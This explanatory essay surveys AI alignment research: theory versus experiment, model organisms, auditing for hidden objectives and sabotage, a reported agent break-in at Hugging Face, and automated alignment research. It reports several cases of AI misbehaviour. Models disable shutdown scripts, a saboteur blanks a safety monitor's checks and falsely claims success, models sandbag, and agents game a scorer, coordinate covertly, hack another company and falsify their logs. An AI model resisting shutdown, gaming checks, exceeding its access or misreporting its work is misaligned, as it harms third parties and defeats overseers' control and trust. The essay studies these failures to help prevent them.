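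Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but it contradicts nothing he knows, so he rejects the algorithm. He can check the story by adding details. Perhaps the system changes some configuration files, which creates a security hole that people can't recognise, and then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If he couldn't make the details fit together, he would drop the story.

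Christiano also has a story in which giving the raters AI assistants to point out what they have missed still fails. The system may have found its model of the world through a search too large for anyone to break into pieces for assistants to redo. It could then predict what code is running on a computer the cameras don't show, while the raters and their assistants could not. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such things "eliciting latent knowledge", and Alice failed to solve it in Wentworth's story about newcomers.

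Christiano next considered searching only for models of the world that people can understand. In his first story of how this could fail, the system simulated the world atom by atom, without learning how the atoms relate to anything people care about. The story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a fully detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. This reassured him only until he realized that a system using a simpler but still alien description of the world would cause the same problem.

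Christiano thus found fault with three algorithms, and with one of his own objections, without running an experiment. To observe the camera story, he would have needed a system able to fool its raters, which is what he was trying to avoid building. Reasoning like this gives quick feedback, but the feedback comes from a person's sense of what is plausible. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked in the comments how he knew that a failure story was good enough to act on, Christiano replied that he had "a pretty low bar" and treated a story as plausible until somebody showed that it wasn't.

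If researchers set a low bar for rejecting algorithms, they will reject some that would have worked. Accepting an algorithm because nobody has thought of how it fails is more dangerous. Christiano hopes for convincing arguments that an algorithm is safe, along with some years of trying and failing to find a plausible failure story, but he doesn't expect a proof. How much evidence the failed search provides would depend on how good the searchers were at imagining failures.

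He is somewhat encouraged by cryptography, where early researchers also told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually developed exact definitions. But cryptographers can eventually describe an attack completely, whereas a story about the world always leaves something out. Attackers may also help cryptographers by exposing flaws the designers never imagined, but nobody would want to learn about a flaw in an alignment method from a superhuman AI system.

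The feedback can also be slower than the method suggests. Shah recalled that people had raised much the same worry about AI assistants years earlier, with the example of translating between two languages using helpers who each know only one. He thought Christiano's later objection was mostly a clearer and more general version of that worry. Christiano answered that he had never thought the approach was free of failure stories, and that he had left theory for a while to help start applied work.

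Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding an algorithm that survives his test, and said the estimate came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He also saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that there would be no big theoretical insights and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theory succeeded, he expected the practical work that followed to be far larger than the theoretical work.

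ARC, the research institute he founded, has since moved closer to measurement. One of its researchers describes a plan to detect structure in a model as training adds it, and to use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, even if no one has ever seen the model fail catastrophically. Researchers could presumably test such a method on common failures, but they would still have to trust it for failures too rare to count.

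### MIRI's theoretical programme

Open Philanthropy's reviewers were lukewarm about MIRI's papers in 2016. According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), it wanted to clear up confusion about ideas such as "alignment" and "optimisation" so that later developers could understand the problem properly, which Soares called deconfusion. MIRI never expected such papers to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AI. As an example of deconfusion, Soares couldn't think coherently at ten about why eight plus infinity is still infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

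Soares also gave the example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed Faraday's intuitions in a few lines of mathematics. The example shows how much a good formalism can help. But Faraday got his intuitions from years of experiments, so the example is weaker support for theorists who have nothing comparable to experiment on.

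In 2017, MIRI began new projects alongside Agent Foundations, hoping to find a basis for AI other than gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce errors. Its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions and tried to do so quickly, but they judged a result by how much confusion it removed. They admitted that, for the time being, outsiders would have to recognise this mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. MIRI also kept most of the work private by default. In November 2018, it reported that nobody on the team expected the research to die out soon.

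Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was uncertain whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed, and he had no failed system to examine to find out. He stopped partly because he thought the work was going too slowly to be finished before others built AGI, so even a sound theory might have been worth abandoning.

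MIRI's confidence in research continued to fall. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that it had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving at the end of the month to work independently. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described its governance work as largely finding out how to halt the development of superintelligence.

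Not everyone at MIRI drew the same conclusion. In a footnote to the January update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should do more empirical work. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that, in their personal opinion, Agent Foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

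MIRI's history is a reason to distrust researchers' own sense of progress. The people who knew its 2017 projects best were excited about them in 2018, but by the end of 2020 the most senior of them had given up. This is not enough to conclude that theory doesn't work, because the project that Soares called a failure involved a good deal of engineering, and outsiders can't learn which ideas to avoid from unpublished work. MIRI's change of priorities is also not evidence that experiments would have done better, since MIRI was pessimistic about most of the alternatives, including the experimental ones.

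### Did language models refute an early argument?

Language models gave researchers a rare chance to compare an old theoretical argument with evidence. Yudkowsky had imagined a genie that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws the mother out of the building. A safe wish would have to cover everything else the person cares about, such as the mother getting out unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He thought the scene was fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

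In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's leading thinkers should expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. GPT-4 generally did what people intended and could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. Barnett said that one difficulty MIRI had expected was specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would, and that developers could now get something close to that by asking a model. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

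Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to pursue those things. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because a complicated target is harder to put into a system's preferences than a simple one. This is the orthogonality thesis again. For example, a coding assistant that cheats on its tests may be able to explain that its user wanted something else.

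One participant summarised Barnett's side as saying that a very short instruction, to ask GPT what is good, could now replace a long description of human values. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. The critic is right that access to good answers doesn't make a system act on them. But a model is more useful to developers than a stranger on the phone, because it can answer millions of questions during training.

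MIRI's older writings offer some support for both sides. Its 2017 agenda stated that a system able to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them, which is Yudkowsky's point. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which is closer to Barnett's. A defender of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett therefore seems right that getting AI to work out the intended goals has turned out to be easier than MIRI suggested, and Yudkowsky seems right that we learned much less from GPT-4 about how hard it is to make AI pursue them.

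MIRI's critics and defenders could not agree on how much MIRI should have changed its mind, because nobody had written down beforehand what a system like GPT-4 would be unable to do. If MIRI had predicted in 2016 that no AI system short of AGI would judge everyday outcomes as well as an ordinary adult, GPT-4 would have counted heavily against it. If it had predicted that models would judge outcomes well but still act against those judgements in a particular kind of test, researchers could have run the test. Without a prediction of either sort, critics relied on what MIRI had written and defenders on what they remembered thinking was important, and people can honestly disagree about both.

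Some participants became more specific as the argument went on. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from others about as reliably as humans. Another participant asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. One answer was that it would be encouraging if developers could make a language model that nobody could jailbreak, without relying on extra filters. The two sides could agree on the result of that test, though it wouldn't fully show what a model cares about. Soares had made this kind of commitment in 2016, when he gave numerical predictions of what Open Philanthropy's reviewers would say.

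### What abstract work is good for

Researchers who want to correct their mistakes sooner may prefer experiments. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, complain that writing on existential risk from AI lacks a grounded discussion of risk. They recommend learning from engineers who keep dangerous systems safe in other industries, and describe how empirical researchers can influence AI systems that don't exist yet. A good benchmark, for example, makes a vague goal concrete and gives many research groups something to work on. A group that does badly on it can find out the same day. Abstract work usually lacks such fast feedback, and the argument about wishes went on for years without any result that could have counted against it.

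Hendrycks and Mazeika still see a use for abstract work. They value research that identifies dead ends or new hazards, which fairly describes the orthogonality thesis and Christiano's failure stories. Their list of speculative hazards includes deception and power-seeking, and they explain power-seeking much as Bostrom did, by noting that power helps with many goals. An experimenter who had never seen these arguments might not have thought to test for deception or power-seeking.

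They also warn against explaining accidents as a single chain of events from root cause to failure. Such chains leave out influences like competitive pressure, a poor safety culture, or operators who have seen so many alarms that they ignore them. Christiano's stories are chains of this kind. One story is still enough to reject an algorithm, because he needs only a single plausible way for it to fail. The omissions matter more when he can't find such a story, since a laboratory that ignores its alarms can cause a disaster even with a method that nobody could fault on paper.

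## How much do experiments on today's systems tell us about later ones?

Researchers can find out within days that an idea is wrong, but only for the models they test it on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a method for choosing experiments on current models that should also teach researchers something about later ones. The team had come to think that researchers easily fool themselves, partly because of its own year of work on sparse autoencoders, and it wanted every project to include a test the project could fail.

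### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

A project of this kind starts from a "North Star", a goal that would matter for the safety of future AI, such as identifying hidden goals in a powerful system. Nobody can work on that directly yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task with a clear result that they can try on a current model. Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by whether success would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. Reducing the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder fails this test because the team could not name a goal it clearly served.

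Researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as rewording a prompt or reading what a model writes while it reasons, and build something complicated only if those don't work. They may also explore without a task in mind, but they set a time limit, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. When the time is up, they look for a prediction that follows from their ideas and test it. If they can't find one, they should normally move on.

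The team followed these steps to investigate why models resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, was working through maths problems on a computer. Its instructions said that the computer would shut it down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. The shutdown script was on the same computer, and the model sometimes disabled it. Models sometimes did this even when the prompt explicitly asked them to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preservation that Bostrom's argument predicts. The team's North Star was to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, and its proxy task was to explain this case.

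The researchers first read Gemini's reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the maths and accept the shutdown, and sometimes put the maths first. If so, it should stop resisting once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority. They changed the prompt, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the project without examining the model's internals.

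This success brought them somewhat closer to the North Star, because their explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. But they had explained only one model's behaviour. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team could not investigate another company's models, and could only guess that a model specialised in coding may treat a shutdown script as another problem to solve.

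The team might not be very troubled by this, because it expects most of its findings about present models to be of little direct use later. It mainly hopes to learn which methods work. The method here, reading the reasoning and then testing the explanation with a new prompt, could still be useful when the explanation is different. But it requires models to reason in words that people can read, and future models may reason in lists of numbers instead. DeepMind's team thinks detecting deception in such models will be extremely important, but is so unsure what they will be like that it would rather wait than study a poor substitute.

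Some researchers use proxy tasks more sparingly. Jack Lindsey, who led Anthropic's work on suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, finds them useful as a final check but not much help during the research. His team wondered what would happen if it pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. A higher rate of misbehaviour would have been a bad target, because researchers could reach it by damaging the model.

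A reader who commented on DeepMind's essay objected more broadly that people who plan around goals and results expected in ten years will miss the most important discoveries. He asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. The team concedes that he might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But they suspect that too many researchers already follow their curiosity. Newton and Darwin are also a poor guide to how often curiosity leads to important discoveries, because people forget the researchers whose curiosity led nowhere.

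### Planting a flaw on purpose

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be fine or the auditor may have missed something. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this lack of ground truth as a reason to study model organisms instead. These are models in which researchers have planted a flaw, so they know what an auditor should find. The term comes from biology, where people study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals.

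One way to plant a flaw is to train a model on examples of it. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and gave it real tasks from Anthropic's staff. They then deleted the instruction and the model's reasoning from the records, and trained the model on the rest. The trained model sabotaged some tasks without being told to. In one test, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation return nothing, and reported that it had solved the problem.

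Researchers can also give a model a flaw by training it on descriptions of that flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had behaved badly in a particular way. A model trained on these documents behaved the same way when told it was PRISM-4.

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model still have to check that they planted the one they meant to. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, but a model that scores badly may have lost the ability to do better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when given a password. This showed that the model still had the ability, but the paper calls such a model an "imperfect proxy". A future system might underperform as part of a plan, and researchers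 would have no password to reveal its hidden ability.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find an objective hidden in a model. One group trained a model to seek high scores from reward models (the automated graders that developers use in training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

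That is encouraging, but four teams are very few. If they were equally able, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 30 to 95 percent. The investigators could also search a set of documents, a small fraction of which came from the training that planted the objective and were obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind admired the experiment but pointed out that some solutions amounted to a fancy search through this data, which might not work on a real hidden goal. The game also had no model without a hidden objective, so there was no penalty for being too suspicious. The sandbagging experiment later added models that were not sandbagging, so that false accusations would count against the investigators.

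People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI system can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator from Anthropic that found the same hidden objective in 13 percent of its attempts. The investigator tended to fix on its first idea, and the success rate rose to 42 percent when Anthropic combined the findings of many investigators. By repeating the game with different tools, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. These figures may be too favourable because Anthropic developed the investigator on this same game.

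Anthropic's findings about interpretability tools did not hold up well on other model organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models in AuditBench by planting 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four ways. They also used an AI investigator, which could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time by conversation alone and 58 percent with its best tool, which had a second AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave it little help with any kind of model, so someone who had chosen tools for these models based on the earlier result would have chosen badly. The investigator, the models and the autoencoders all differed from those in the earlier game, so we can't say which difference mattered.

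Treutlein and colleagues came closer to testing what a company does before it releases a model. They prepared five models, three of which were saboteurs. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each, and Sam Bowman, who reviews such material when Anthropic audits real models, had two hours to decide which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do one time in 32.

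The automated auditor's reports pointed to only one saboteur. The auditor had noticed clear sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. His task was harder in one respect than a real audit, because even the innocent models behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic releases.

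It was easier in a more important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. One of them received an improper order to release another AI model outside the company. Before refusing, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was sabotage, that the order might be a test, and that refusing would earn trust it could abuse later. If it hadn't written this down, an auditor would have seen only a model that obeyed the company's security policy.

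### Why a planted flaw may mislead

Developers usually plant a flaw quickly in a model that has already finished its normal training. A flaw that arose on its own would probably develop alongside the model's other habits and abilities, and might be harder to separate from them. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much the planting method affects whether anyone can find the flaw.

How well a tool helps find a model's flaws seems to depend a great deal on how the model was trained. In AuditBench, the best tool helped the investigator succeed in more than 80 percent of its attempts on models trained on descriptions of a behaviour. On models trained on examples, the tool was modestly better than ordinary conversation, and it lost most of that advantage when Sheshadri and colleagues had also used their stronger method of training the models not to confess. They did not make sure that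 every version of a behaviour was equally strong, so some flaws may have been easier to find because the models showed them more often.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to remove that explanation. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food whenever food came up, and planted each quirk in seven different ways. They adjusted the training until nearly all the versions showed the quirk about equally often. Then they looked for it with several interpretability methods, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

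Equally strong quirks differed greatly in how easy they were to find. No training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest quirks to find, but the most realistic one often produced harder ones. In this method, the researchers repeated a stage of the model's original training with altered data, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else. Quirks became much harder to find when a fresh model learned them only from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that present model organisms may be poor substitutes for naturally occurring cases. Their own models have about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear how far this conclusion applies to larger models.

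Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can also hide a planted flaw from some tools, so researchers can't treat every success at finding one as an upper limit. They studied models that decide whether to buy a car by following a secret rule. The original developers had trained these models to answer only yes or no, and one of them gave no reasons even when asked to explain its decision. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, the models kept more of their general ability. In the models whose ability improved most, the rule also tended to become easier to find with the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they point towards.

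They saw the same pattern in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the more the logit lens revealed about its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. Only three quirks were involved, so the 19 results are not independent. Wang and colleagues recommend checking every model organism for lost abilities and unnatural answers, and then moving it part of the way back to the original model:

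new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If q is 1, the model keeps all of the flaw and the damage, and if q is 0, it is the original model again. Researchers look for a value of q in between, where the model keeps the flaw but most of the damage is repaired.

This makes a model organism more like the model it was made from. Nobody knows whether it also makes the organism more like a model that became misaligned on its own. Such a model might differ from an aligned one in many ways, and there are too few natural examples to check.

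Some researchers avoid showing the model any examples of the flaw. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses a model trained only on conversations in which the user is right and the model agrees. If the model then agrees with users who are wrong, it has acquired the flaw without seeing an example. The researchers still chose the training data with this result in mind, but developers could choose similar data without intending the result, so I would trust this kind of model organism a little more than one trained on examples of the flaw.

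### Will the results carry over?

Even a perfectly realistic flaw in a current model is only a proxy for flaws in later models, and a proxy can stop tracking what it stands for without anyone noticing. Sheshadri and colleagues found a small example of this. Running the whole investigation took a lot of resources, so while developing tools they used a less demanding measure, checking whether a tool's output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this measure didn't help the investigator, because it rarely used them, missed the clues among irrelevant output, or failed to work out what the clues meant. The researchers discovered this by running the whole investigation, which they could not do for a system whose work humans cannot check.

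DeepMind's team advises researchers to keep trying to break their own proxies, test them on unfamiliar data, and replace any that stop tracking the long-term goal. This should catch the failures researchers can imagine. Researchers can also build some of the future difficulty into an experiment. For example, if people won't be able to judge a superhuman system's answers, researchers can practise on a current model whose answers they don't read themselves and show only to a weaker model. This reproduces the difficulty of judging a more capable system, but not the danger that such a system will try to exploit the people judging it.

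A change in how developers build AI could make many results irrelevant at once. DeepMind's team admits that someone who expects dangerous systems to be very different from language models has little reason to be excited about its approach. It replies that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's, and that people who understand the latest models will be well placed to adapt to their successors. The first point is persuasive only for the next few years. But people who expect a different kind of AI don't know what kind it will be, so they can't easily choose better experiments. MIRI's early programme shows the risk of preparing for a different kind of AI, since Open Philanthropy's advisers thought it especially unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded.

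Nate Soares raised an objection in 2022 that would apply even if developers kept the same methods. He argued that a system's abilities may at some point begin to carry over to almost every kind of task, and that its alignment may not carry over with them. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for most of prehistory people's desires served that end well enough. Human intelligence later proved useful for chemistry and space travel too, and people used it to invent contraceptives. Soares thinks abilities carry over more readily because plans based on false beliefs tend to fail, which corrects bad reasoning, but nothing similar corrects a system for having goals its makers didn't intend.

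If he is right, safety methods could pass every test before the change and then fail, so we could learn almost nothing from those tests about whether the methods will work afterward. But developers, unlike natural selection, can try to examine and correct a system's goals. They can test the system repeatedly as its abilities grow, provided that the change is gradual enough to give them time.

Current models provide some mixed evidence about whether dispositions spread along with abilities. General-purpose models are useful partly because they follow instructions in situations that their developers never trained them for. Researchers have also found emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more broadly. Both findings suggest that a disposition can carry over to new situations, which gives some support to Soares's critics. But developers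 would still have to instil the right disposition, and Soares could answer that the change he has in mind hasn't happened yet.

A track record across several generations of models would help somewhat. Suppose a researcher predicts that her method will work on the next model, and is right twelve times in a row. If each new model is an equally hard test, a method that fails on 22 percent of models would have about a 5 percent chance of producing this record (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so she could be fairly confident that her method's failure rate is below 22 percent. But Soares predicts that some later model will be a much harder test than these twelve, and her record can't rule that out.

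### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed this as an experiment on misalignment. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents had done it. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

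OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a program by using one particular weakness, and was told that using any other method would count as failure. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Most of these had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

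Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents had already found out how to generate the codes, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they spent days trying to get around this. They were wrong about the check, and could have had perfect scores by submitting the codes.

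Most of the evidence about the agents' motive comes from their written reasoning, which may not be what caused their actions. Here their actions fit the explanation they gave. They had little need to steal answers they could generate themselves, and one of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the programs in the test.

The incident strongly supports the old concern that systems will pursue a high score when developers wanted something else. It also supports a modest form of Bostrom's argument, because the agents sought passwords, wider access and control of other computers to help them cheat, without anyone having to give them a desire for power. The agents also cooperated, which matters for Carlsmith's hope that a group of AI systems could be kept from acting together. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their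 own tasks, so that others could learn from the results.

The agents realised that the attack was unethical and unauthorised. Most joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research and tended to help their peers. This is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect, since they understood the rules and broke them. It also resembles what Soares fears, because their skills carried over to an unfamiliar situation better than their respect for the rules. But they had been looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, so the new situation can't be the whole explanation.

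More than 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was spreading took part in it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Only a small fraction of the agents OpenAI launched had found the board, so we can't infer from the 90 percent figure how often a typical agent would join such an attack.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was not a model organism built to show dangerous behaviour, so the result answers the complaint that researchers only find the flaws they planted. The test was unusual, though, because it used impossible tasks and a huge number of agents running side by side.

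The behaviour also recurred. Agents had been leaving each other messages in June, and OpenAI erased these on 6 July. By 8 July, new agents had started two separate message boards, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. This may not be an independent replication, because OpenAI has said that agents were already using such boards in training in May. If they picked up the habit there, the June and July episodes had a common cause.

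Evidence on deception is harder to interpret. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent succeeded in faking small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer and showed no interest in disguising their reasoning from people. An agent that cheats a scorer this way has many of the skills it would need to deceive its developers, but the incident doesn't show whether it would try to.

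The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances, how training had produced their behaviour, or whether it could be corrected. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to analyse it. These copies made mistakes, often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could have lied without the investigators noticing.

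The incident also doesn't show what a system would do if it could stop people from intervening, because the agents lost their access when Hugging Face locked them out. Researchers could learn more by putting the main model back in the same situation and changing one thing at a time, as DeepMind's team did with Gemini and the shutdown script. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model for such tests, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

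## Can AI systems that do research close the gap?

Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to analyse one attack, and many people hope such systems will take over far more of safety research. The systems would begin with projects whose results people can check, and researchers would use that work to find ways of checking the other projects.

### Carlsmith's plan

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries that AI systems will speed up the development of more capable AI while safety still depends on people, who are few and work slowly. He wants developers to aim first for an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be easier than aligning a superintelligence, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also build the research system. Many fast copies of that system could then do much of the remaining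 work.

Developers can build an AI system that does good research only if they can tell good research from bad. Otherwise, they will train it to produce research that merely looks good. Sometimes they can judge research by a single number, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. Biologists and physicists usually have no such number, but they can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Conceptual research has no such checks, and philosophers and futurists disagree far more and for longer.

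Carlsmith therefore expects AI systems to take over empirical alignment research before conceptual research. He thinks empirical alignment research is about as easy to judge as biology or physics, and in some ways easier to do, because researchers can look at every number inside a model and don't have to wait for cells to grow. Companies also want AI that can do biology, so they have their own reasons to learn how to judge its work. But he warns that mistakes in alignment may do more harm, because a company may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed argument for a system's safety, whereas it can repeat a failed training run.

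AI systems that could do empirical research would then help people learn to judge conceptual research. Suppose developers keep some recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. They could ask physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory, to work out those results with the model's help. The procedure might involve a debate between copies of the model, or breaking the problem into smaller questions. If the physicists reached the right results, the developers would have some reason to trust the same procedure elsewhere. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help.

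When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can still assess whether the system that produced it is trustworthy. Developers might train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones whose answers they also know, and use the results to predict how it will do on even harder problems. This method fails if the model is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues a goal of its own, because it could behave well only on the problems people can check. Carlsmith hopes developers can prevent or detect scheming. He thinks getting good research from a scheming system is possible but "quite scary".

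One reader of the essay doubted that safety research could keep up even so, because capabilities research may be easier to automate. Companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by something like revenue, whereas alignment depends on human judgement at every stage. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says only that the plan has a real chance of working, and that it also needs developers to slow down enough to carry it out.

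### Anthropic's automated researchers

For *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic had Claude look for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers ten known failures to reduce and withheld one test of each.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test the AI researchers never saw |
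|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | New games from a collection already in use |
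| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Describes people differently because of their group | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data-protection law |
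| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, five AI researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each one read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model. The AI researchers shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

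On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how far the training had moved the model towards a perfect score of 1:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.85 has closed 75 percent of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero. This made it harder to get a high score by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

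The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the AI researchers never saw, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the AI researchers had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over. This is good evidence that a varied set of tests can keep a proxy useful under some optimization pressure, though showing this required a separate test.

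With these fixes, the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic therefore overstated the result when it announced that Claude had found the fixes without degrading the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it lowered a capability score by more than about 11 to 13 points, because they tested too few questions to detect smaller losses reliably. They say this check rules out a collapse but can't show that capabilities are unchanged.

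### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The AI systems' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

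Unlike the AI researchers, the people had no feedback loop, because they could not try out their ideas and improve them. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have looked good by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85 percent of the gap that Claude closed with 20 percent for the human researchers, but the second figure is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best of those proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison and that people at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

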